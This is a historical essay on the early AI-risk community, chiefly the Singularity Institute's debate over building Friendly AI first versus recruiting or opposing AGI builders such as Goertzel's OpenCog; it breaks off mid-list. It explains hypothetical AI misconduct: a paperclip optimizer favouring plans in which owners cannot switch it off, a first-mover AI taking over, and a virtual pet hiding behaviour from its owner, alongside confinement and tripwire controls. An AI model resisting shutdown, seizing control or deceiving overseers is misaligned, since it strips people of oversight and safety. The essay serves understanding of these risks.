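# Whether the early AI risk community should have recruited or opposed AGI builders

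## The Singularity Institute and the people building AGI

Between 2000 and 2013 the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit, argued with its supporters about a few researchers who said openly that they meant to build a machine as capable as a human mind. The Institute's best-known figure, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had come to think that such a machine would kill everyone unless its makers first worked out, in detail, what it should aim at. Ben Goertzel, one of the most visible builders, disagreed. But the two men knew each other, and so did many of the people around them. They wrote for the same books, spoke at the same events and for a while shared money, so whether to recruit or oppose the builders was a practical question about particular people.

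### AGI, hard takeoff and Friendly AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to learn and reason across about as wide a range of tasks as a person. A program that plans driving routes beats any human at that one job and can do nothing else; an AGI could take up route planning, then contract law, then bridge design. People in this dispute used the term loosely. When Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, summarised the Institute's beliefs for readers of the website LessWrong, he described AGI as a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way, which is a much stronger claim. (Holden Karnofsky then co-directed GiveWell, a group that evaluates charities.)

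Self-improvement connects the weaker meaning to the stronger one. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that artificial intelligence past some threshold would snowball, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, the Singularity Institute's name since 2013) recounts in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. An AI good enough at designing AI would produce a better version of itself, that version would find improvements the earlier one missed, and the cycle would continue until AI far surpassed human ability. A hard takeoff is the fast form of this process, a jump from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI that happens too quickly for people to correct mistakes.

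Nobody could show how fast the process would run. Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky debated online in late 2008 whether AIs could improve their own capabilities in this way. In an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Goertzel (2010) called a hard takeoff possible but expected a fairly gradual climb first, up to an AGI that had very obviously shown the intelligence of a highly intelligent human. If the climb is gradual, the makers of an early AGI can treat it as an experiment and learn from it, but otherwise they may get no second try.

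The other half of the worry concerns goals. Suppose a company has a program whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which ranks plans by how many each would yield. A weak program of this kind favours plans such as ordering wire earlier in the week, and the factory does well. A much more powerful program with the same ranking could foresee the results of almost any plan and carry most of them out. It would rank plans in which its owners can't switch it off above plans in which they do, because it would make more clips, and it would rank plans that turn all the world's metal into clips higher still. The ranking involves no hostility towards people, but it counts only clips, so killing people would not lower a plan's rank.

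Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed from the start to keep goals that are good for humanity as it improves itself. Its makers would need to give it the right goals and have some assurance that it would keep them when it rewrote its own code. By Karnofsky's account, the Institute held that the things humans value are a tiny part of what a machine could pursue, so an AGI built without special care would almost certainly have the wrong goals.

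### A would-be builder changes course

Yudkowsky began on the builders' side. On the first day of 2000, when he was twenty, he published *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 2000), a plan for bringing about the singularity, by which he meant the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. He set 2010 as the target date for a self-improving AI and said that 2005 would be better. He saw AI as protection against other technologies. He thought nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out the human race, so he wanted a superintelligence in place before anyone had nanotechnological weapons. Programmers around the world would share the work as open source, and an industry would grow up around the code as one had around the Web. A new non-profit would start with one or two full-time developers and expand to a couple of dozen people once it found a major sponsor. He also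 wanted supporters to be ready to fight or evade attempts to regulate AI, and he mentioned Australia and, if necessary, China as places where the project could go.

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a secondary chronology. They soon dropped the idea of an open-source industry in favour of a private research team. When the Institute received tax-exempt status in April 2001, Yudkowsky announced in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that its long-term purpose was still "to directly implement the Singularity" by building the first transhuman AI. He added that the Institute was beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other AI projects. Within a year of its founding, the Institute was both competing with other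 builders and trying to convert them. Its public pages kept a hopeful tone for some time. A passage from one of them, copied in Nova's blog post *The Singularity Institute* (2004), describes humanity creating smarter-than-human minds within "the next few years or decades".

The scheme of 2000 has little to say about what the AI should aim at. Yudkowsky had an argument for not worrying about that, which Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructed with some pain from his thinking of 1997. Either life has a meaning or it does not. If it does not, all outcomes are worth the same and no choice matters, so the case drops out of the calculation. If it does, humans have failed to agree on the answer for 2,500 years, and a superintelligence would do better. Write *p* for the chance that life has a meaning and *V* for the value of building a superintelligence in that case.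 The expected gain from building is then

*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pV*,

which is positive however small *p* may be, provided that *V* is positive. The trouble is in the proviso. Yudkowsky had assumed that any mind which worked out what is right would thereby be bound to do it, and so that a superintelligence would act well without anyone telling it how. Looking back, he saw no ground for treating whatever moves an arbitrary mind to act as the same thing that people mean by "right". Take the assumption away and *V* could be anything, including the loss of everyone alive.

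Yudkowsky gave up this view slowly. The Institute released version 1.0 of his *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001, but by his own later account he still thought of Friendly AI as something one should do just to be sure. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he says that at the time he did not think he knew whether a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips. To his embarrassment, his thinking changed because of a science-fiction story he was trying to write. The plot needed a mindless physical effect that forced events into a narrow range of outcomes. He already knew of two things that did something similar, natural selection and human intelligence. Adding a third led him to the general concept of an optimization process, which squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible.

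This mattered because the word "goal" suggests a person who has the goal and might reflect on it and think better of it. Yudkowsky now pictured a mechanism with two parts, a model that links possible actions to their outcomes and a utility function that scores each outcome. With a different utility function, the same mechanism would steer toward different outcomes, and nothing in it would make it decent by default. He reexamined his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out the human species and filled the space within its reach with generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

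Readers objected at the time. One of them, Roko, replied that human minds do not work this way and that nobody had to build an AI that did. Karnofsky raised a similar doubt in 2012. He noted that route-planning software scores the options and shows them to the user, who decides, and complained that the Institute had never properly argued why an AGI should be different. So people disputed throughout the period whether an AGI would be an optimizer of the kind the Institute feared, and a builder could reject that claim while accepting that an optimizer with the wrong function would be lethal.

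The change seems to have happened in late 2002 or 2003, and by the end of 2004 at the latest. Yudkowsky's main accounts come from 2008, and he warned in them that he was unsure of the order of events, "let alone what year". In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) puts the decisive moment in late 2002, while the wiki page by Yudkowsky and Ruby, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, gives 2003. In a December 2004 message to the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky (2004) already refers to his old belief in "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences as a mistake.

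Yudkowsky stopped rushing to build AI. He recalls telling himself that he was not ready to write code and would not proceed until he knew positively that it was safe. In 2003 the Institute cancelled Flare, its programming language for AI work, but it still aimed to build AI. Its tax filings for 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", as the Timelines Wiki reports. In 2012 Karnofsky still understood the Institute to be seeking either to build such an AI or to give the theory to others who would. AGI builders who heard the Institute's warnings could therefore reasonably suspect that they came from a rival.

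### Two small groups around 2008

Tyler Emerson became executive director of the Singularity Institute in March 2004, and the organisation moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. Over the following winter the investor Peter Thiel led a fundraising challenge that matched donations up to $100,000. In 2009 the Institute's budget could cover a handful of salaries and not much else. Karnofsky gives it as $541,080 and notes that a theft that year took $118,803 of it, more than a fifth.

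The Institute's audience was much larger than its staff. Yudkowsky's essays on the blog Overcoming Bias, and later on LessWrong, attracted readers who cared about AI risk and had opinions about the Institute's strategy. Its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, began in 2006, and the Institute reported attendance of about 1,000 in its 2011 strategic plan. Not everyone who gave money or lent their name to the Institute shared its theory. Karnofsky looked for statements by Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil endorsing the Institute's specific arguments and found none. From watching them speak at the Summits, he guessed that both disagreed with the Institute, and that Thiel thought faster innovation in general was good. This is one observer's impression, but it suggests that some of the Institute's support came from people who did not want to slow anything down.

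The AGI researchers are harder to count, since no organisation employed or represented them. They talked on mailing lists, and in March 2008 they met in Memphis for the first of a series of AGI conferences. Most people in artificial intelligence worked on narrower problems and did not claim to be building a general mind. Yudkowsky described the AGI scene as an insider, but he was hardly neutral. He wrote that people gained status in it by having code, or at least a startup that would write code once it had funding, and that some had already raised venture capital by promising returns in five years. By his account, people lost most of their status if they said they did not yet know how to build an AGI and were trying to find out. Goertzel replied in the comments under Yudkowsky's post that trying to find out how to build an AGI already had a name, theoretical AI research, and that a fair share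 of academics did it.

That exchange shows how close the groups were. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, argued in the same comments that a small team trying to solve a harder version of the problem was unlikely to finish first. Yudkowsky had written a chapter for *Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2007 volume that Goertzel co-edited. In 2008, the Institute and Goertzel's company Novamente provided the seed money for OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. Goertzel also took the title of Director of Research at the Institute, although by his own account he directed no research there apart from OpenCog. The tie weakened after Emerson handed the leadership to Michael Vassar, who was president from 2009, but Goertzel stayed on as an adviser, spoke at the Summits and sat with Vassar on the board of Humanity+, a transhumanist association.

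Neither group carried much weight outside its own circle. GiveWell (2010) thought that AI brought enormous risks and upsides and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion", but it did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors. Luke Muehlhauser became executive director in 2011 and began making the organisation more professional. Karnofsky's long critique followed in 2012. The Institute became MIRI in 2013, according to the EA Forum, and turned from public outreach towards mathematical research. Meanwhile, mainstream machine learning researchers increasingly looked like the people who would build AGI.

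### The choice

Someone who shared even part of Yudkowsky's worry, and who knew a builder or two, could try to work out Friendly AI and build it before anyone else built an AGI without it. This would depend on the safe design not taking much longer than the unsafe one. They could join the builders, bringing money or labour, and hope to make a project safer faster than they helped it succeed. They could try persuasion, and trust researchers who understood the danger to act on it. Or they could try to slow the work down by refusing to help, arguing that nobody should do it, or seeking restrictions, though this would achieve little unless it reached most of the people able to do the work.

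One person could favour several of these courses of action at once. The Institute itself had combined building with persuasion since 2001. A clearer example is a commenter on *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), the opening post of a LessWrong series on strategy, who worked with the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. He expected efforts to stop dangerous AI projects to fail, but thought that offering companies useful help with safety might work. He wanted to convince AGI researchers of the risk, and was organising a conference partly with them. He also wanted more funding for the Singularity Institute, though he doubted that anyone could complete Friendly AI in time. In the meantime, he hoped to steer builders towards "oracle" systems, which would only answer questions. Others replied that it might be right to push the builders to make no AGI at all, and that safety guidelines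 for oracles could leave researchers believing they had dealt with the problem. He granted that this was possible, but said that in his experience, getting AGI people to admit that there might be safety issues was over 90% of the battle.

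## Building Friendly AI first

Yudkowsky's own answer was to build Friendly AI before anyone else built AGI. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a critique on LessWrong, Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala (2013) reduced the Institute's research plan to two steps: develop a perfect theory, then turn it into a safe, working AGI before anyone else has an AGI of any kind. They expected the theory to include a decision theory, an exact account of how an agent should choose, which the AI would have to keep endorsing as it rewrote its own reasoning. The theory would also need a formal description of human values, or at least a procedure for determining them. For this procedure, Yudkowsky proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which was roughly to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

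The plan was for a tiny group to do all this. A critic commenting on *What just happened*, a later retrospective on AI alignment, recalled the plan as involving "a small team and potentially just 1 philosopher".

People who followed the Institute still disagree about how far it meant to build Friendly AI itself. Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, says that its plan around 2013 was to build "a world-altering Friendly AI". Dai, a LessWrong contributor who had argued against the plan since 2004, first wrote that the AI was meant to take over the world, but toned this down after others objected. One commenter, who had spent hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, remembered them trying to make technical progress, create a public research field and improve the judgement of the people who would make the big decisions. He accepted that the older plan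 might predate his contact with them, and after rereading threads from the time he was more convinced that people had argued for just building the AI. Dai's description therefore looks about right for the years up to 2013.

### Why a small group might be enough

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter he had drafted by August 2006, Yudkowsky explained why a small group might set out to decide humanity's future. He sorted strategies for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group defects, and he thought that halting a technology usually required unanimity. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group, such as a legislature or a profession, and can succeed despite a few holdouts. It also takes decades, because somebody has to build a political movement and most movements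 fail. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place to complete a particular task. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, he wrote, but vastly easier than achieving global political change.

On his account, nobody can choose freely among these, because which of them can work depends on the facts about AI. Suppose that no single AI can do catastrophic damage and that many Friendly AIs can hold off a few bad ones. Human society was in a similar position before nuclear and biological weapons, when a criminal could do harm but not end civilisation. A law that made researchers publish their safety methods, or punished those whose AIs did damage, might then be enough even if some people broke it.

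The first AI past some threshold may instead decide the outcome for everyone. The threshold might be the point at which each self-improvement triggers more than one further improvement. An unfriendly AI that got there first could wipe out humanity, while a Friendly one could prevent any hostile AI from arising. Yudkowsky called this a first-mover effect and gave *Homo sapiens* as a precedent, since our ancestors were only slightly ahead of the chimpanzees' ancestors but ended up with all the technology. If AI works like this, Friendly AI has to succeed in only one place and only once, which a small team could conceivably achieve. But that team must succeed on its first try, before anyone builds an AI to a lower standard.

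He also described a worse case, in which one AI is strong enough to destroy humanity despite any protectors, yet no AI is strong enough to stop people from building more. If researchers kept building AIs, they would eventually build one that destroyed humanity. Only unanimous restraint could help, and he did not expect it. He thought this balance of abilities was unlikely.

Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were the most probable course, though he claimed no precise calculation. He also argued that preparing for a first mover made sense even for readers who were unsure. If no first mover appeared, a team that had prepared for one could switch to making most AIs Friendly, and its technical work would still be useful. But if one did appear, a team that had prepared only for slow growth would die.

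Technical work done for a local strategy may well carry over to a majoritarian one, but by Yudkowsky's own account a majoritarian strategy takes decades of movement-building. Someone who spends those decades on a local strategy and then learns that AI is advancing gradually will start the political work very late.

### Ordinary people at AGI conferences

A local strategy still needs a reason to think that other projects will not finish first. Yudkowsky's reason was his low opinion of the people running them, which he set out in *Above-Average AI Scientists* (Yudkowsky 2008). At one of the first AGI conferences, he had met a man who led a funded project at a major corporation, with AGI as its declared goal. The man had better credentials than Yudkowsky, years more experience, plenty of computing power and probably at least three times the salary. Like nearly everyone in the field, he was writing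 code without waiting for a theory precise enough to keep a self-improving system stable. People often told Yudkowsky that someone like this would build AI first, and journalists asked him whether the law should stop such a person.

When Yudkowsky mentioned evolutionary psychology over lunch, the man turned out to be a creationist. Yudkowsky thought it impossible to understand minds well enough to build one while rejecting the process that had produced them. He was more struck that nothing had kept the man out, writing that there was "no test you needed to pass in order to start your own ...". One reader replied that a scientist's religion outside work is harmless. Another answered that this belief was about where cognition comes from, so it bore directly on the man's job.

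Yudkowsky treated the creationist as an extreme example and explained the rest of the field by self-selection. In the early days nobody knew how hard general intelligence was, so a first-rate researcher such as John McCarthy would attempt it and find out. By 2008 someone like Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, knew his limits and made his name on problems he could solve. The people still aiming for AGI were therefore mostly those who had failed to see the difficulty. Still, the average person at an AGI conference seemed to him a level above the average at an ordinary AI conference, though well below the field's leading names. He allowed exceptions, among them Steve Omohundro, who had written about the drives that advanced AIs would tend to have.

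This is why he stayed calm when yet another project promised general intelligence within five years. He did not consider the builders evil, or dangerous as individuals. "Only the mob of them is dangerous", he wrote, because a community can learn from its members' partial successes and accumulate tricks that happen to work. Natural selection had produced human intelligence by keeping lucky accidents and adding to them, and even an average engineer is far cleverer than natural selection. So the community might eventually stumble into AI, with about as much control over the result as evolution had over us.

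Winning over or defeating one builder removes a single contributor from a process that does not depend on any single one. It would also make sense to worry less about what a project promises than about the results it releases, so an open-source effort like OpenCog could matter even if it never came near its goal.

Yudkowsky said he would reconsider if a breakthrough filled the field with people of Norvig's ability, because nobody could then predict how well AGI researchers would understand Friendly AI by looking at the current ones. He did not say which way it would go. More able people might grasp the problem sooner, but they would also be much more likely to build something. In 2013 he debated strategy with two young scientists at Stanford: Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who moved into machine learning the following year.

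All of this rests on Yudkowsky's impressions from a few conferences and some websites. He also argued that only people of sufficient ability can see differences at this level, so a sceptical reader cannot check his ranking. Shane Legg belonged to the same small scene and went on to co-found DeepMind, so at least one individual builder mattered a good deal. One commenter on the essay objected that most innovation comes from gradual improvement by ordinary people, and that AGI might grow out of steady improvements to something like Google's search engine, with no precise theory. For that kind of work, he wrote, fifty people with master's degrees would be worth more than one genius. Another commenter thought that the best programmers and mathematicians might well be fifty times as productive as people barely able to attempt the work. Yudkowsky could have accepted much of the first commenter's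 picture, since it is close to his own account of the mob, but they differed over whether the process would end badly.

### Who could join

Yudkowsky set a much higher bar for his own team. He recalled a friendly man who was eager to start on Friendly AI, and to whom he could not explain that the man had no hope of meeting it. The man said that if someone with a master's degree in chemistry was not intelligent enough, Yudkowsky would not have much luck finding help. Yudkowsky argued that people, himself included, cannot easily distinguish levels of ability above their own. The creationist had plenty of credentials, so credentials could not settle the matter either.

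His other requirements mostly appear as complaints about what the builders lacked. He wanted people who would hold off from coding until they had a sufficiently precise theory, and who could explain mental events entirely in terms of parts that are not themselves mental. He took an interest in psychic powers or reincarnation as a sign that someone could not give such explanations. He also wanted people who "spoke fluent Bayesian", meaning that they habitually reasoned about how far each piece of evidence should shift a probability. He valued this so much that he told readers who were fluent themselves to exempt any AGI researcher they recognised as fluent from these criticisms. He had met one bright young man at an AGI conference who met the standard, but the man worked at a hedge fund.

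Finally, he expected people to measure themselves against an ideal. As a young man he had compared himself with others who announced AGI projects, and had formed far too high an opinion of himself as a result. He thought he should have compared himself with Norvig or with E. T. Jaynes, a physicist known for his work on probability.

The team would need more than intelligence, because its members would eventually have to decide whether to switch the machine on. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Institute, argued around 2011 that a main reason for having a small team was that it could stop and abandon a design it could not show to be safe. Others wondered whether anyone could select people who would do that. One commenter on the LessWrong post *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* suggested that a researcher who was perfectly rational 99% of the time but had occasional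 fits of rage might be more dangerous than a slightly less rational colleague with a steady temper. The same commenter thought that good team rules might smooth out such lapses. Another was most worried about errors caused by concern for status. A project designed to make one small group the most important people in history would strongly encourage such errors.

### Partial safety for other people's machines

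Fox and Sotala granted that the Institute led in Friendliness theory, since almost nobody else was working on it, but saw no reason to expect it to lead in building AGI. The designs they could examine, such as OpenCog, were big, messy systems that combined many heuristics (imperfect methods that often work). A team free to use whatever worked would move faster than one that had to derive its design from theory and keep it safe. They thought the Institute's machine would end up messy too, and compared it with AIXI, a mathematical definition of a perfect agent that its proponents had implemented only in toy systems.

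People at the Institute had told Fox the opposite, that their design would have a decisive advantage. They argued that nobody can add safety afterwards, so research on Friendliness settles basic questions of architecture that every AGI project faces, and whoever settles them first saves a great deal of work. But a rival could save the same work by taking the results. A commenter explained that researchers may first have to learn how to build an AI that pursues any goal it is given, and then spend much longer specifying the right goal to make it Friendly. Someone who obtained the first part of the research could skip the second.

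When Fox pressed the question, someone inside the Institute, apparently Muehlhauser, conceded that there was no reason to expect the Institute's design to be ahead, and that it "probably won't" be. This was a major concession, because the plan was to finish first. He said the Institute could still try, and would decide case by case what to publish. It could also try to influence the leading AGI researchers of ten to forty years later, who would probably not be the current ones.

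What Fox and Sotala wanted was some work on imperfect safety measures for imperfect AGIs, such as ways to confine a system before any intelligence explosion. They argued from numbers. Suppose that the Institute has a 10% chance of achieving complete safety. They would prefer a strategy that offers only 40% safety, if there is a 40% chance of achieving it. Multiplying the chance of completing each approach by the chance that it works gives

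theory: 0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10

partial measures: 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16.

They had made up these figures for illustration, and they recommended pursuing both strategies in parallel. Elsewhere on LessWrong, another commenter compared the same two products and argued even more strongly against theory. He thought the formal route made winning the race many orders of magnitude less likely, while a promising informal route had more than a 1% chance of a good outcome if it won.

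Yudkowsky replied in the thread that the second 40% was an illusion. He had seen many proposals that felt to their inventors as if they might have a 40% chance of working, and he was sure that each had none. Put zero in its place and partial measures are worth nothing. His argument for putting zero there concerns repeated self-modification. Let *p* be the chance that any one rewrite corrupts the AI's goals, and let the rewrites be independent of each other. The chance that the original goals survive *n* rewrites is

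(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

He imagined a billion rewrites. If *p*, the chance that any one rewrite corrupts the goals, is one in a million, their survival is practically impossible. If *p* is one in a billion, they survive with a probability of about 37%. To keep the total risk near 1%, *p* would have to be about one in a hundred billion, and no loosely designed safeguard is nearly that reliable.

He proposed avoiding a fresh risk at each step. Computer chips are highly deterministic, so exact methods might be possible, such as requiring a proof before each rewrite that the new version keeps the old goals. A mistake in the method could still be fatal, but the team would run that risk once instead of a billion times. He insisted that this was not perfectionism, because only people who held themselves to the stricter standard would think hard enough to discover that the chance of doom they had put at 60%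 was really close to 100%.

But proofs can contain errors, and Fox asked what the backup was. One commenter proposed several layers of defence, each fallible, including triggers that would shut the AI down if it did something it should not. Yudkowsky accepted such tripwires as a fallback because they might reveal an unsafe approach early enough for the team to abandon it. He called it suicide to patch the fault and carry on as if that had fixed the AI, but he expected careless builders to do so.

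The reply depends on many rewrites with nobody checking in between, as in a hard takeoff. If an early AGI improves slowly, people can inspect it after ten changes or a thousand, and the survival formula starts again from a system they have examined. A defender of the critique made essentially this point. Fox and Sotala had already granted that heuristic safety is hopeless in an immediate explosion. They doubted that an explosion would follow the first AGI so soon, and they thought an estimate of 99% based on intuition should be treated as about 70%.

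In their own figures, partial measures have an expected value of 0.16 and pure theory has 0.10. If partial measures help only in a slow takeoff, and the chance of one is *s*, their expected value falls to 0.16*s*, which exceeds that of pure theory only if *s* is above 62.5%. With the 30% that remains after Fox and Sotala's discount, it is just under 0.05. On those numbers, the Institute would be right to put its main effort into theory, and Fox and Sotala would be right that some effort should go elsewhere.

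One participant argued that even a slow takeoff would not help if nobody had an exact account of the goal. People could not debug a poorly understood AGI without knowing what they wanted it to do, or ask it to solve a problem they could not state, and in the long run such machines would be in control anyway. Sotala, who was also doing work for the Institute, replied that he expected a hard takeoff eventually but thought a long, softer period might come first, in which confinement and similar measures could help a cautious team. He admitted that these measures would not stop other teams from building unsafe machines.

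### One more dangerous project

Some critics thought the Institute would make things worse even if it did its work well. One LessWrong commenter asked readers to imagine *N* projects in the world, each of which might almost succeed and so might destroy everyone. A project by the Institute would bring the total to *N* + 1. It would aim to make a system that was general, self-improving and independent of human help, which were the features that made the others dangerous. The commenter wanted people to build deliberately limited tools that could make the existing projects safer.

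The reply was that the extra risk from one more project shrinks as the number of projects, *N*, grows, while its contribution to safety stays the same or even increases, because the eventual winner may use its results. This is only half convincing, since a project's chance of winning also shrinks as the field gets more crowded. Its contribution to safety therefore stays constant only if other projects adopt its ideas, which is less likely if it keeps its best results secret, as the Institute sometimes meant to.

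Whether the objection succeeds depends largely on what an early AGI could do. If nine projects are equally likely to finish first, the winner decides everything, and each project has a 5% chance of ending well, then the overall chance of a good outcome is 5%. Adding a tenth project with a 40% chance of ending well and an equal chance of winning raises that to 8.5%. If this careful project is slow and has only a 1% chance of winning, the overall chance rises to about 5.4%. With a first-mover effect, the extra project therefore helps, though perhaps not by much.

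If no AI can prevent the others from existing, and each of the nine has an independent 10% chance of causing a final catastrophe, humanity survives all of them with a probability of 0.9⁹, or about 39%. A tenth project with only a 2% chance of catastrophe lowers this to about 38%. In this case, any additional project does harm, however careful it is. But Yudkowsky compared this case to dealing cards and thought it improbable. If takeoff is slow and no single AI can do irreparable damage, an extra project does little harm but is also much less necessary.

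Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 2008 about the locality of AI takeoff as well as its speed. Locality here means whether one project could pull far ahead of everyone else or many would advance together by exchanging results. Yudkowsky's plan requires a takeoff that is both fast and local.

Dai suggested that research on Friendly AI might make unfriendly AI arrive sooner. An opponent accepted that the research could raise the danger within any given number of years, but said it also lowered the chance that people would never solve the problem. He put that chance at about 95% if research began before scientists could copy human brains into computers, and at 97% if it did not. Neither estimate was based on data. Someone else replied that people should not accept a predictable loss soon in exchange for a distant benefit that nobody can forecast.

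### Objections that remain if the theory works

Dai's retrospective gives several arguments that he says were sufficient to reject the plan at the time, regardless of what people later learned about the technical difficulty. The Institute was relying on its own new and controversial philosophy. A small team could not be confident that it had found every hidden problem, so it would either never launch its AI, which made the plan pointless, or launch it anyway, which made the plan reckless. Success would have given enormous power to a few people whom most of the world, if informed, would not have trusted with it. He also thinks the plan encouraged others to join the race.

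A 2013 LessWrong post, *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, took up the worry about philosophy by looking at how past attempts to solve philosophical problems had gone. On that record, a Friendly AI team was very unlikely to have complete and correct answers to all the problems it would face. Shulman's argument about teams that can stop is the natural defence against the charge that such a project is reckless, but it does little to show that the project is worthwhile, since a team that stops has not prevented anyone else from continuing.

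A commenter who defended the plan, while estimating that he was one-quarter playing devil's advocate, replied that listing its defects proves nothing, because its supporters already considered it very bad and thought every alternative worse. He argued that a large international project would also have to improvise its philosophy, overlook hidden problems and concentrate power, and that if it waited for global agreement, someone else would build AGI first. He assumed that superintelligence depends more on good ideas than on enormous computing power, so somebody would eventually build it whatever anyone decided.

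Dai's alternative was to delay AI and first produce more geniuses, for example through embryo selection, who could then work on the problem. Yudkowsky had considered enhancing human intelligence more generally in his 2006 draft, but he feared that biology would be too slow, that regulators would refuse experiments on people, and that even a genius would need years to learn a field. He was unwilling to adopt a strategy that would fail catastrophically if AI arrived first, though he said he might switch jobs if he found a safer and easier route. He has since rejected a race by anyone, however well-intentioned, as he and Nate Soares explain in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Dai's defender also doubted the plan to produce geniuses, arguing that existing ones had done more to advance unsafe AI than safe AI and that having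 more of them would probably speed up both.

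## Working alongside AGI builders

In January 2008, the Singularity Institute began paying Gustavo Gama, a full-time systems engineer, and Joel Pitt, a part-time AI developer, to write software for AGI researcher Goertzel's OpenCog project. This was some months before Yudkowsky published his low opinion of AGI researchers. *The Open Cognition Project*, the front page of OpenCog's wiki, lists the Institute as a founding sponsor and a major source of money. Goertzel's company Novamente supplied staff and other resources.

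Emerson announced the project to supporters at the end of February in the Singularity Institute's *February 2008 Update* (2008). He described a shared platform where researchers could combine their programs, with a fast common store for knowledge and a scheduler to run whatever reasoning or learning methods they added. Goertzel led the work as the Institute's Director of Research. His co-manager, David Hart, was the Institute's Director of Open Source Projects and also ran his own company.

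It is unclear how much the Institute spent on OpenCog. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of the Institute's tax filings, gives no separate figure, and the reviewer asked the Institute to itemise its programme spending more fully. If the money went mainly on the two programmers, it came to less than two full salaries a year. That was still a real commitment for an organisation whose three largest donors had together given $323,000 in 2007. In 2008 the Institute ran its only deficit between 2002 and 2009, apparently because it was spending the previous year's surplus.

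OpenCog gained publicity as well as money. Google paid for eleven students to write OpenCog software that summer, and in October about thirty people came to a developers' meeting in Mountain View. The organisers thought interest from the Institute's Singularity Summit had increased attendance.

Goertzel's title suggested more authority than he had. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, a biography from those years, describes him as overseeing the direction of the Institute's research division. In practice he ran only OpenCog, and by his account occasional talk of working in a more unified way led to nothing. By one insider's account, the Institute partly wanted credibility. Outsiders had complained that it wrote no code and that Yudkowsky had no academic credentials, so it took on a software project and a professor, but the insider saw no sign that either had helped. When a critic on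 LessWrong later cited Goertzel as a former Institute researcher, someone inside the Institute replied that he had never drawn a salary there and had long opposed its ideas, and that his only connection was that Emerson had once thought it a good idea to fund one of his projects.

The partnership therefore depended heavily on one executive, who left. In MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (February 2009), Michael Vassar told prospective volunteers, donors and researchers to contact him instead of Emerson. According to Goertzel, the Institute decided that OpenCog was no longer within its focus, and after some delay he gave up a title that no longer described anything. The Institute still listed him as Director of Research when he spoke at its Summit that October. By withdrawing, the Institute gave up its place in OpenCog, but the project continued without its money. Goertzel's chronology says he became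 a visiting academic at Xiamen University in China that year and began a project there that used OpenCog to control a humanoid robot.

### Learning from weak systems

Emerson devoted a section of his February update to safety. He expected that even a highly successful OpenCog would fall far short of AGI in its early stages, so the deeper ethical problems would arise only later. In the meantime, the Institute's staff and colleagues could study those problems alongside the people writing the code. He expected the risks of open-source AGI to be a major subject at a workshop after that year's AGI conference, which many of the builders would attend.

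Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin was due to give a paper on the same subject at the conference. He thought that a broad community of developers could provide oversight that a small, insular team could not, which was an argument against the sort of team Yudkowsky wanted. Emerson, who relayed Hibbard's view, acknowledged that publishing the code would become riskier as the software became more intelligent.

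A partnership also gave the Institute's theorists something to test their ideas on. In *Research Areas* (2011), a description of its research programme, the Singularity Institute said it wanted a mathematical theory of general intelligence, and of ethical general intelligence in particular. It conceded that nobody had yet connected this work with practical AGI designs. OpenCog was one such design, and its stated aims included tools and protocols for AGI safety.

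Goertzel expected most of the understanding to come from experiment. The title of his talk at the 2009 Summit listed virtual pets, robot children and artificial bioscientists as paths to beneficial AGI. People would teach such systems, watch how they behaved as they became more capable, and revise the theory and the software together. For example, if a virtual pet learned to share its toys but stopped once it had learned to hide them from its owner, its makers would have discovered a fault in how it learns ethics without anyone being hurt.

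This approach needs time to get from virtual pets to a science of machine ethics, and Goertzel's forecast left little. The New Atlantis (2009) reported from the Summit that he had given a 2006 talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and now said he had seven years left, though the original estimate had assumed that people really tried.

### The four premises of the Scary Idea

Goertzel stayed on friendly terms with the Institute's leaders. But in October 2010, after some of its sympathisers commented on his blog that they hoped OpenCog would fail, he wrote an essay explaining why he disagreed with them. The version on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) website defines the Scary Idea as the claim that progress toward advanced AGI, without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" or something closely analogous, is highly likely to end the human race against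 its will.

He accepted that AGI might wipe out humanity, and thought the same of nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrower kinds of AI. His quarrel was with "highly likely". He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for it, so he put one together himself from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
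- Human value is fragile as well as complex, so an AGI with roughly human values is likely to drift into something with little or no respect for them.
- Hard takeoffs are fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people will have little hope of stopping them.
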